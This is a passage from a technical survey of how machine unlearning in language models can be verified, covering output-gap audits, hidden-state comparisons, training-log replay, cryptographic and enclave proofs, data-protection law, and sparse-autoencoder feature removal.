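| Gradient difference | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1.000 | 0.968 |
| NPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| PDU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |
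| RMU | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| SatImp | No | Partly | No | No | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SimNPO | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| UNDIAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| WGA | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1.000 | 1.000 |

No method passes all four tests. The results also depend on the model, since SatImp fails the audit at 3 billion parameters and passes it perfectly at 8 billion.

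The AUROCs are somewhat inflated because Tiwary and colleagues computed four statistics for each model and reported whichever separated the two sets best. The four were the log-probability gap, two measures of how far the whole output distribution moved, and a change in entropy. Their scores can differ greatly. In one comparison for gradient difference, the log-probability gap scored 1.0 and the entropy measure scored 0.0.

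They attribute the failures to these methods not explicitly constraining the probability of forgotten answers. That can't be right for gradient ascent, whose loss only lowers that probability. Gradient ascent more likely fails because nothing in its loss protects retained answers, so it damages them too. If every answer loses probability, the gap doesn't show which ones were forgotten.

### Why a wide gap isn't evidence of removal

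The gap compares how two model versions behave, so, like any other output score, it can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. RMU has an AUROC of 0.998 in the table, but its forgotten answers came back strongly in the relearning test in *Distance Is Not Enough*.

A nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped giving an answer it was meant to forget, because the test measures only whether the answers meant to be forgotten lost more probability than the retained ones. In one published sample, a model unlearned with DPO still names a fictitious author's "Seoul Leadership Literary Award", as the original model did.

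The test can also fail an honest provider. A provider who retrains the model without the novelist's web page but keeps the forty articles meets the standard definition of unlearning, yet may produce almost no gap.

Tiwary and colleagues' remedy for methods that fail the audit is further training, which they call GapWiden. It penalises any forgotten answer whose gap is below a margin m and any change to retained answers:

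L = E_f[max(0, m − G)] + E_r[h(gₜ)]

E_f and E_r are again averages over the forget and retain sets, gₜ is the gap at one token, and h is a penalty that grows as gₜ moves away from zero. Here m is 6, so the typical token in a forgotten answer has to become about 400 times less likely (e⁶ ≈ 403). CEU, gradient ascent and SatImp all reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the 3-billion-parameter model with this training.

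The scores were almost bound to improve, because the loss directly rewards the quantity that the audit measures. As with the models trained to lower their J-Access, the improved score is poor evidence about what remains in the weights. Forcing a fixed margin could also push the probability of answers far below what a model that was never taught them would assign.

### The original model still writes the answers

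GapWiden makes it easier for an outsider to notice which data the model has unlearned, so Tiwary and colleagues add a second stage, GapVeil, which controls what users see. It works as follows:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the gap between the two versions on that draft, and sends the draft to the user if the gap is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise, the original model drafts again with the content words of the rejected draft blocked, up to three times. If no draft passes, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

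The unlearned model therefore serves only as a filter, while the model that trained on the novelist's page still drafts every reply. By the standard definition this is suppression, however well the unlearned model does in the audit.

In one published sample, the original model generates the claim that several health-science courses use a fictitious author's books, and the final system generates much the same claim, that institutions around the world use them as textbooks. In another, the final system replaces an author's real university post with a false statement that she has no tie to any educational institution, which a person who asked to be forgotten might find more objectionable than the truth.

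When the forget and retain sets overlap, the filter also blocks knowledge that the model should keep. On MUSE's news texts, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

### Comparing hidden states in both versions

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that a provider can satisfy output-only checks without changing the model's internal representations. Their alternative, Representation Unlearning Verification, runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their hidden states. The auditor doesn't need the weights, gradients or training logs. Four measures describe how each input's representation changed:

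- *Activation Route Shift* measures how far the sets of active and most active units changed.
- *Representation Shift* is the cosine distance between the old hidden vector and the new one.
- *Neighborhood Persistence Gap* finds the input's nearest neighbours among some reference examples in each version. It is 1 minus the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If six of ten neighbours stay the same, the gap is 1 − 6/14 ≈ 0.57.
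- *Manifold Rank Drop* measures how closely the input sits among reference examples with the same label, as a percentile, and subtracts the new percentile from the old. A fall from the 70th percentile to the 20th scores 0.5.

Any further training can change hidden states, so the audit compares the forget set with an equal number of retained examples. It then shuffles the group labels many times to find how large a difference chance would produce. The provider passes if at least two of the four standardised differences exceed a limit set by the shuffled results.

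In tests on image classifiers, the audit correctly accepted 98.9% of models that had unlearned a whole class or person, and 94.9% of those that had unlearned a 10% sample of the images. These figures are averages over three image sets and six unlearning methods, two exact and four approximate.

Several controls test whether the audit responds to the right kind of change. It correctly rejected about 95% or more of models that had simply trained for longer on all the data, and about 93% or more of those that had unlearned different data or trained further on the images to be forgotten. Zhou and colleagues also had models unlearn only part of a request:

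| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, sample of images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The audit does respond to how much the provider deleted, but a provider who skips a quarter of the request will usually pass.

In the tests behind the 98.9% accuracy figure, a decision counts as correct if the audit accepts a model on which the researchers ran an unlearning method, even an approximate one, whether or not relearning could bring the data back. The audit therefore verifies that the requested data had a distinctive effect on the hidden states. This is stronger evidence than a change in outputs, but it is not evidence that the information is gone.

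The method would be harder to apply to the novelist. With one web page and one retained page for comparison, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so chance could produce the observed result half the time. The auditor must also trust that the hidden states come from the submitted model and that the provider uses the same model to answer the public. Zhou and colleagues' method addresses neither issue. They name generative models as a next step, but a language model would be harder to audit this way because its facts have no class labels and it produces a hidden state at every token.

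### Evidence that exposes what was deleted

TAPE proves that an update concerned a deleted image by reconstructing the image, which would be a serious privacy breach if anyone other than the image's owner did it. Comparisons of language models carry the same risk. *TRACE* (2026) reports recovering every word of at least 90% of the deleted TOFU texts from the weights of Llama 2 7B before and after unlearning, for all six methods tested. The models had trained specifically on those texts, so the rate could be lower for a page that appears once among a trillion tokens. Still, the result means that the old model versions providers often keep for auditing are a privacy risk.

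Access to both versions of a model can also expose other people's data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that a user who requests deletion and can query the model before and after it can better infer whose data the provider retained. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that unlearning can make deleted texts easier to identify and reconstruct, even for attackers without access to the weights.

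Tiwary and colleagues measure this trade-off directly. Their attacker sees only the deployed model's text and looks for odd responses, such as refusals and repeated phrases, to distinguish forgotten authors from invented ones. The attacker's advantage is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. GapWiden raised this advantage from 0.11 to 0.26 for CEU and tripled it from 0.10 for gradient ascent. GapVeil then brought it to between 0.11 and 0.15 for every method, so with gradient ascent the forgotten authors were no better hidden than before either stage.

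Evidence and privacy don't have to conflict when someone sees only the new version. A retrained model responds to the novelist's page as it does to any other text it wasn't trained on, so an outsider would notice nothing unusual. But if the original had memorised the page, comparing the two versions would reveal a wide gap. The conflict therefore depends largely on who holds both versions. If the model is open, anyone may have both, and Tiwary and colleagues warn that the gap between them could help an attacker extract the deleted data.

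A provider can reduce the risk by keeping both sets of weights private and reporting only the result. But the provider then chooses the statistic, the threshold and the comparison data, and the novelist has to trust the result. An independent auditor could examine both versions in confidence, but the provider would have to keep the old model, and any information it contains about the novelist, until the audit ends. Destroying the old version before the audit would protect the page better, but nobody could then repeat the comparison.

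## Logs, replay and cryptographic proofs of deletion

Comparing two versions of a model can show that an update had a distinctive effect, but it can't show that training without the novelist's page would have produced the new weights. The weights alone can't prove this either, so some researchers check the procedure instead. They organise or record training so that a developer can redo the affected part without the page and give others evidence of having done so.

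### The cost of one deletion with SISA

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, the scheme described earlier that trains a separate model on each shard of the data. To further reduce the computation needed for deletion, the developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each addition.

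Suppose a developer has 1,200 records in four shards of 300, and each shard has three slices of 100. A shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, then on all three. With one pass per stage, it processes 100 + 200 + 300 = 600 records, and the four models together process 2,400. An ordinary model trained for two passes over all the data costs the same. If the novelist asks for one page to be deleted, the cost depends on which slice holds it:

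| Slice that holds the page | Stages to repeat | Records to process |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Last one | 299 |
| Second | Last two | 199 + 299 = 498 |
| First | All three | 99 + 199 + 299 = 597 |

The average is 465, about a fifth of the computation needed for full retraining. In the best case, deletion takes an eighth of that computation, a reduction that matches the general factor of (R + 1)S/2 for S shards of R slices.

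The saving shrinks as deletions accumulate. If the forty newspaper articles about the novelist fall at random into 20 shards, about 17 of the shards will contain at least one article. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of deletion requests is less than about three times the number of shards.

With 20 shards of 50 slices, processing eight requests on a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and processing 18 requests on images of house numbers was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder set of images with many more classes, processing 39 requests was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the guarantee then covers only the data added after pretraining,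 which usually wouldn't include a web page about a novelist.

*Machine Unlearning* assumes an honest provider. With SISA, the novelist can't see whether only one shard held the page, or whether the developer retrained that shard at all. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee also requires people's requests not to depend on models the developer has already published, unlike Ben's in the earlier example. If the shards are drawn independently of one another, a guarantee can also cover requests that do depend on those models.

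### Replaying a training run without one record

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and treats its training as a program that a developer can rerun with the same inputs. The idea comes from databases, which keep a log to rebuild their contents after a crash.

A language model trains on small groups of records called microbatches, and the software often adds up the gradients from several microbatches before it updates the weights. For each microbatch, the method writes 32 bytes to a log:

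- a hash of the record IDs in order (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from data)
- the seed for the random numbers used in training
- the learning rate, which sets the size of the update
- the number of the update, and a flag on the last microbatch before it
- the microbatch's length and a checksum that reveals corruption

A separate list with restricted access links each hash to its record IDs. A replay also needs the training data, because the log contains no text, and full checkpoints that include the optimiser's internal state. To delete a record, the developer loads a checkpoint from before the model first trained on it and repeats every later update with the logged seeds and learning rates, leaving out that record. If an update has no records left, the developer skips it without advancing the optimiser's counters.

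A model with one weight, w, shows the effect. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient for a record x is w − x, as in the earlier examples.

| Update | Records | Original run | Replay without the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 and 6 | 0.8 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 1.44 | 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.4 = 1.04 |

The replay ends at 1.04, where the same run without the 5 would have ended. Subtracting only the record's own contribution, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, would give 0.94, because it ignores the record's effect on the second update, which started from a different weight. Replaying from a checkpoint saved after the first update would not work either, because the weight saved there, 0.8, already includes the record's influence.

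The software has to add the gradients in a microbatch rather than average them. If it averaged the gradients of two records, removing one record would double the influence of the other. The software also gives each position its own random numbers, which depend only on the logged seed. If it drew them in sequence, removing one record would shift the draws for all the others.

A replayed model matches the result of retraining with a gap in the batch where the deleted record was. Ordinary retraining would shuffle the remaining records into full batches and end with different weights. In a 2026 revision, X calls retraining with the gap "a deliberately narrow target" and doesn't argue that it is the best version of retraining to aim for.

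### What exact replay requires

Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. To get the same bits, a replay must use the same type and number of processors, the same software versions, and the same division of work between processors. The software will not run if any of these has changed. Before a developer relies on the system, it runs the same 100 training updates twice and checks that the results match byte for byte.

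Bit-for-bit replay makes the forging attacks described earlier harder, because they exploited the small differences that a verifier has to tolerate between honest runs. An auditor who can reproduce a run exactly needs no tolerance, so a forger would need a substitute batch with exactly the same effect as the original. The forger could still get one by replacing the deleted record with an exact duplicate.

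The first version of the paper, from August 2025, demonstrated exact replay on a tiny model running on an ordinary processor. The replay covered only two updates, after which the weights and optimiser state were identical to those of a model retrained without the forgotten records. The revision reports identical results on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The Llama experiment deleted a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors.

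These are much stronger tests, but each used a single graphics processor and handled a single deletion request. They also covered only further training of existing models, because the original developers hadn't kept the necessary log. Large developers train on many processors at once, and an exact replay requires those processors to combine their results in a fixed order, which X hasn't demonstrated.

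### Storage, computation and fallback routes

The log is small: it uses 32 bytes per microbatch, so 800,000 microbatches take up 25.6 megabytes. Checkpoints need far more space. X estimates that each one takes about 13 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 130 gigabytes for one with 13 billion.

Computation is the larger burden. According to the first version of the paper, a replay takes at most the time between two checkpoints, but this is true only if the record was first used in training after the latest checkpoint. If the novelist's page comes up at a random point in a single pass through the data, the developer must replay half the run on average. If the request also covers the forty articles, the earliest of the 41 records will come up about 1/42 of the way through on average, so the developer must replay about 98% of the run. The revised version includes the caveat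 that scattered requests can force an almost complete replay.

For requests that can't wait, the first version offers three other routes:

1. If the model saw the record only in the last few updates, the developer can undo them using stored differences between successive weights. Each difference takes about 2.6 gigabytes for a 1.3-billion-parameter model before compression.
2. If the developer used the data only to train a separate LoRA adapter and left the main weights frozen, deleting the adapter removes the data's influence. The developer must not have merged the adapter into the main weights.
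3. Otherwise, the developer can make a quick approximate update. This is gradient ascent on the forgotten records, scaled by an estimate of the loss's curvature, followed by brief training on retained data. If the result fails a set of leakage tests, the developer runs the full replay.

The first two routes are exact under their conditions, while the third depends on the tests. In the paper's small trial, a replayed model and a fully retrained one scored AUROCs of 0.423 and 0.411 on the privacy test, both outside the paper's accepted range around 0.5. Because the test rejected even the properly retrained model, it is a poor basis for deciding what to release. The trial is also weak evidence about leakage, because the model had hardly learned anything. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between, was about 45,400, close to the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's whole vocabulary.

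The log also doesn't protect against a dishonest developer. Its checksums reveal accidental corruption, but X notes that an operator could replace both a file and its hash. An outsider would have to repeat the run, which requires the original data, matching hardware and a lot of computation.

### Proving the procedure without revealing the data

Cryptography can remove the need to repeat the run. A SNARK is a short proof that a computation on hidden inputs was correct. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a system around such proofs in which the developer may be malicious. It works as follows:

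1. The developer publishes hashes of the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. The hashes commit the developer to these contents without revealing them.
2. Whenever the developer adds data, they prove that they ran the agreed training procedure on it and that none of it is on the deleted list.
3. When the novelist requests deletion, the developer proves that they ran the agreed unlearning procedure, that the record moved to the deleted list, and that every earlier deletion is still there.
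4. The novelist receives a chain of hashes showing that their record is on the deleted list. Because the proofs also establish that the two lists don't overlap, the record can't be in the training list.

Each hash in the chain covers the previous hash and the next deleted record, so nobody can alter an early entry without changing the final hash. The novelist has to trust the hash function and the proof system, but not the developer or any third party. However, someone must check the proof of every later update to make sure the record hasn't returned. The novelist can do this or rely on an auditor.

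Eisenhofer and colleagues timed the system on a linear regression with ten inputs and 100 records, ten of which they deleted. Amnesiac unlearning, the shortcut from the one-weight example, subtracts the updates that came directly from the deleted records.

| Unlearning procedure | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
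| Gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |

The system proves that the developer ran the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure works. Gradient ascent takes the least computation to prove here, but the relearning tests described earlier often revived what it had suppressed. A novelist who accepts a proof of gradient ascent would know that the developer ran it, but not whether it had removed the novel from the model.

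The largest model was a network with one hidden layer of four neurons, or around fifty weights. Proving that it had trained for three passes over 100 records took 24 minutes. The proof system works with whole numbers in a fixed range, so the researchers had to round the model's numbers to a fixed precision and replace one of its functions with a polynomial. Even the smaller Pythia model from the replay experiments has about three million times as many weights.

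### Later proof systems

*zkUnlearner*, from September 2025, also proves that a model was retrained, but leaves the list of records unchanged. The developer commits to a hidden bit for each record, and the training computation multiplies the record by its bit. Changing the bit from 1 to 0 removes the record from training without revealing which records were removed or how many. With separate bits for features or labels, a developer can delete part of a record, such as a face in a photograph.

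To make forging harder, a verifiable random function chooses the batches. It produces random numbers that the developer can't control and anyone can check. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a developer who wants to avoid one record could otherwise search about 3 × 10²³ possible batches for a match. The function limits the developer to 103 batches in each pass.

Random batches don't help if another record has the same gradient, as with the duplicated agency story in the earlier example. *zkUnlearner* therefore adds a proof that flags records whose gradients are very close to the deleted record's. How to handle the flagged records is an open problem, because deleting the other newspaper's copy could infringe its rights, and people could abuse a rule requiring such deletions to remove data that isn't theirs.

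Creating a proof took 0.94 seconds for one update on 50 records, in a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Checking it took 0.2 seconds. The time to create a proof grows in proportion to the number of updates, so proving a million updates of this network would take about 11 days. The tested version also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates the system's public parameters. If that person keeps the secret numbers used to generate them, they can forge proofs.

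*ZK-APEX* (2025) proves approximate unlearning, on the grounds that proofs of complete retraining are impractical. The proof takes less computation because it establishes a weaker claim. The paper covers the case where a provider wants to remove a particular class from models that clients have adapted using their own private data.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the training

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the computer's owner can't tamper with. The processor then signs a statement about which program ran and what it produced. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) combined Intel's version, SGX, with SISA.

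The enclave first trains on the novelist's data and signs a hash of the resulting model. After a deletion request, it removes the record from a compact index of the training data, discards every checkpoint the record influenced, and retrains from the last unaffected checkpoint. It then signs the new model's hash. It can also sign individual predictions together with that hash, so a user can check which model produced an answer. Because users are unlikely to check every answer, Weng and colleagues propose a second enclave that monitors the first.

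They tested the system on a two-layer network with about 77,000 weights and 56,073 shopping records. It needed about 3 megabytes more storage than SISA alone, and saving and loading checkpoints added negligible time. The compact index would show an absent record as present about 0.3% of the time.

The user has to trust Intel and assume that the programs in the enclave have no bugs. Weng and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from clues such as its memory use. The commonly used version of SGX gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory. In 2022, the researchers left graphics processors to future work.

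| Approach | What the evidence establishes | Whom or what the novelist must trust | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | Only one shard's model needs retraining | The developer | Image classifiers |
| Replay | The weights match the logged run without the page | The developer, or an auditor who repeats the run | Language model with 2.8 billion parameters |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | The developer ran the agreed procedure, and the record is on the deleted list | The hash function and proof system | Network with four hidden neurons |
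| *zkUnlearner* | The developer retrained without the record, using batches they couldn't choose | The proof system and whoever ran its setup | Network with four hidden neurons |
| Weng and colleagues | The enclave retrained without the record and used the new model for signed answers | Intel and the enclave's programs | Two-layer network with about 77,000 weights |

Of these approaches, only replay has results on language models, and it gives an outsider the least protection against a dishonest developer.

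### What a valid record leaves open

All of these methods require someone to identify the records to delete. Eisenhofer and colleagues give each record a unique identifier, so a developer could add the novelist's page again under a different user's name without breaking any proof. A public log of added records could reveal the match, but this wouldn't prove cheating, because an honest user may have submitted the same text. The first version of *Unlearning at Scale* searches for near-duplicates before a replay and deletes them too. The search can find a reprinted article, but a new interview that mentions Porto in passing is harder to find.

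In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, held a roundtable with academic researchers and data-protection regulators. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the researchers distinguished information that appears in the data from latent information, which a model can infer. For example, if one text mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another that John's house is in Washington, a model can infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, though no record contains that fact. Retraining can remove only what the developer can find and delete from the data. Even explicit information is hard to find, because people write the same address in many ways.

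A proof about one model also doesn't show that the developer uses that model. Weng and colleagues warn that a provider could unlearn a copy and keep answering questions with the original. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to separate work on proving which model produced a prediction. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the same gap as one that a fully verifiable system must close. The enclave's signed predictions address the gap only for answers that someone checks.

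The evidence can be a privacy risk too. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' scheme, the developer must keep a hash of every deleted record so that the record can't be added back. A hash of a long document reveals little, but if a record contains only a name and a birth city, anyone who has the hash and knows the name could find the city by testing each one in turn. For a similar reason, X recommends that developers compute the log's hashes with a secret key. The replay experiments removed the forgotten text from the data used in the replay, but not from backups or old checkpoints.

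### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as the withdrawal of consent. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so the right isn't limited to one copy. The novelist's birth city is personal data on the original web page and in all forty articles, though the newspapers' freedom of expression may affect what the novelist can demand. Even a valid proof that one page is gone might therefore not settle the legal question. X does not claim that replay alone satisfies Article 17.

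The GDPR doesn't specify whether a model's weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance that someone could extract training data about a person, directly or through queries, must be insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board also noted that regulators can order a developer who trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

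The anonymity test concerns what people can extract from a model, so extraction and relearning tests are more relevant to it than a training log. If the model still answers "Porto" because of the forty articles, replaying the training without the web page, even flawlessly, won't make it anonymous. A model could pass without any log if nobody could realistically extract personal data from it.

US orders to delete models have focused more on how a company obtained its data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The order applied whether or not anyone could recover a photo from those models. Weng and colleagues cite the Commission and the UK's data-protection regulator as requiring a developer to retrain or delete the model to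 comply with a deletion request. Proofs of training fit this kind of duty better, because they concern which data the developer used. But a proof of retraining doesn't show that the developer destroyed the old weights, so regulators still depend on inspections and on statements like Everalbum's, which carry a penalty for lying.

The researchers at the roundtable described the same mismatch. When someone objects to the use of data in training, blocking an output is no substitute for removing the data. Retraining without the data also doesn't guarantee that the output will never appear, because a user can supply the information in a prompt.

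### What developers do in practice

All the systems in the table are research prototypes. The researchers at the roundtable agreed that developers weren't routinely using exact or approximate unlearning in July 2025. Most developers used filters to block unwanted material in users' questions or the model's answers, and some also fine-tuned their models not to produce it. This was informed outside opinion rather than company disclosure, since the named experts were four academics, though one also worked at Microsoft.

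A filter leaves the novelist's page in the training data and "Porto" in the weights. One of the experts warned that users can get around filters, and argued that what a model stores matters even if the model doesn't normally output it.

Developers could instead collect deletion requests and carry them out together the next time they train a model from scratch, so that one training run covers many requests. But the experts thought removing a lot of data at once could make the new model worse. They also pointed out that as model families mature, developers may update an existing base model instead of training a new one, which could leave the novelist waiting years for the deletion.

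They also suggested planning for deletion before training begins. A developer could train on low-risk data first, save a checkpoint, and only then add the data people are most likely to want removed, so that deletion would require much less replay. If every page about a living person came in the last tenth of the run, deleting any number of those pages would mean replaying at most that tenth.

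## Methods that remove named components

Some unlearning methods remove particular components of a model's weights or hidden states, after the developer has described what each one represents. If the descriptions are right, an inspector can read a list of what was removed. A training log can't provide this, because even a complete list of training documents doesn't show what the resulting weights do. Researchers have tried this approach on finished models, and also by arranging training so that a topic ends up in weights the developer has chosen.

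### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state mixes many topics, so a single number in it rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state h as a sum of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the state:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

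h = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b_dec + e

Here σ is a function that sets most activations to zero, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a column of the decoder matrix. The error e is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training minimises the size of e plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero. Autoencoders typically learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features (*DECODE*, 2026).

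A developer can suppress a topic by finding features that are active mainly on texts about it and clamping them, which means fixing their activations at a chosen value. If a feature's activation is 3, clamping it to 0 subtracts 3dᵢ from the hidden state. Clamping it to −20 subtracts 23dᵢ, which removes the feature's contribution and pushes the state far in the opposite direction.

### Early results with clamping

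Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test using WMDP's biology questions in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They discarded features active on more than a small share of Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and from the rest chose those most often active on texts related to bioweapons.

Feature 9163 in Gemma 2B responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, mainly on the correct option, A. With the feature clamped to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to around −18 to −20 made the model switch to option C with equal confidence. The feature's highest activation on the biology texts was 10.88, so changing the answer required a negative value larger in magnitude than any activation the feature reached on those texts. If this feature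 alone had carried the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough to change the answer.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the feature's direction mattered. They used the chosen features only as detectors and, whenever one was active, pushed the state along a random feature's direction. This made unlearning much less effective in Gemma 2 2B, but it worked as well as the original method in the older Gemma 2B. In that older model, the named features determined when the intervention took place, but they don't explain why the answers changed.

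Clamping 10 to 50 features in Gemma 2 2B could match RMU's forgetting, but it damaged answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did. Clamping also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the clamp gets the original model.

### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced the side effects by first checking whether a prompt concerns the forbidden topic. For each prompt x, their method computes

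ρ(x) = share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active

and clamps the features only if ρ(x) exceeds a threshold. A typical threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on retained text, so about 5% of that text would trigger the clamp. If the threshold were 30%, for example, a history question with one stray mention of a virus would pass through unchanged.

The researchers used only WMDP biology questions that Gemma 2 2B answered correctly in every order of the options. After unlearning, the model got 29.6% of them right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 50.0% after RMU and 59.2% after Farrell and colleagues' method. All three methods kept about 99% of the correct answers on other subjects. On MUSE's news articles, the score for questions about the forgotten text fell from 29.5 to 0.4, but verbatim copying fell only from 21.2 to 11.8.

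In the relearning test, an attacker could fine-tune the model on the WMDP questions themselves but couldn't remove the clamp. When the clamp was active only after fine-tuning, accuracy rose slowly with more training. Accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes through the data when the clamp was active only during fine-tuning, and for about seven when it was active both during and after. The clamp still only suppresses the knowledge, so it suits only a provider that keeps its weights private.

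### Changing the weights permanently

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses features to guide a lasting change to the model. It selects features active on many more tokens in the target texts than in the retained texts, then keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the target texts. It then trains a LoRA update to lower these activations on the target texts while keeping hidden states on the retained texts close to those of the original model.

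In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, while RMU lowered it to 34.5%. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. In Gemma 2 2B, RMU caused slightly more forgetting than CRISP but again reduced accuracy on ordinary biology questions more.

A developer can list the features that CRISP targeted, but the LoRA weights come from gradient training and are no easier to interpret than those of other methods. The features' lower activations are weak evidence of removal because training directly rewarded lower activations, just as lower J-Access is weak evidence in models trained to reduce it. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist and leave resistance to extraction for later work.

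Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edited the weights directly. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so their method, PISCES, takes an autoencoder trained on those outputs and applies it to each value vector v. It works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens to every feature and select those whose top or bottom words clearly belong to the concept.
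2. Compute each selected feature's strength m in every value vector, and find its largest strength, M.
3. Choose the value vectors in which m is at least τM, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. In those vectors, replace m with −μM, where μ sets the strength of the edit, and rebuild the vector from its features. The sign is reversed where the feature or the vector's coefficient works in the opposite direction.

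The researchers erased eleven concepts, such as golf, baseball and Harry Potter, one at a time. They then retrained each model on text about the erased concept after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. All figures are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, concept | Similar subjects | Concept after retraining | Llama 3.1 8B, concept | Similar subjects | Concept after retraining |
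|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost identically until the model is retrained, when PISCES resists relearning much better. Even with PISCES, the retrained model regains about two-thirds of its original accuracy. Some of this may be new learning rather than recovered knowledge, but the two can't be separated because there is no version of Llama trained without text about golf to serve as a control.

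The edit may explain part of the recovery. The researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50, so an edited vector pushes against the concept at least four times as hard as any vector originally pushed towards it. Like the made-up memory that cancelled "Porto" earlier, the edited vector can outweigh other weights that still promote the concept. If retraining weakens that push, the knowledge in those other weights can reappear in the model's output.

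*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used open-ended questions to compare the feature-based methods on eight concepts. In Gemma, concept accuracy was 6.5% after PISCES, 2.5% after CRISP and 8.2% after RMU. In Llama, it was between 4.8% and 5.5% for all three methods.

### A deletion record for Greek culture

PISCES edits come closest to being deletions that someone else can retrace. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe erasing "Culture of Greece" from Gemma 2 2B in enough detail to show what a record of such a deletion could contain. Entries in italics are additions an auditor would need.

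| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can no longer answer questions about Greek culture |
| Versions | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned; *hashes of the weights before and after, and of the autoencoder for each layer* |
| Search words | "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", chosen by hand, then expanded automatically to include words such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland" |
| Features removed | Eight, including one whose top words are forms of "Greek" in several languages; *layer and index number of each* |
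| Features rejected | For example, one that lists "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians" alongside "Greece" |
| Edit | *Values of τ and μ; every value vector changed; size of the unexplained change in each* |
| Accuracy afterwards | 27.2% of the original on Greek culture, 88.3% on similar subjects, 101.2% on general knowledge |
| Accuracy after retraining | 68.1% of the original on Greek culture |
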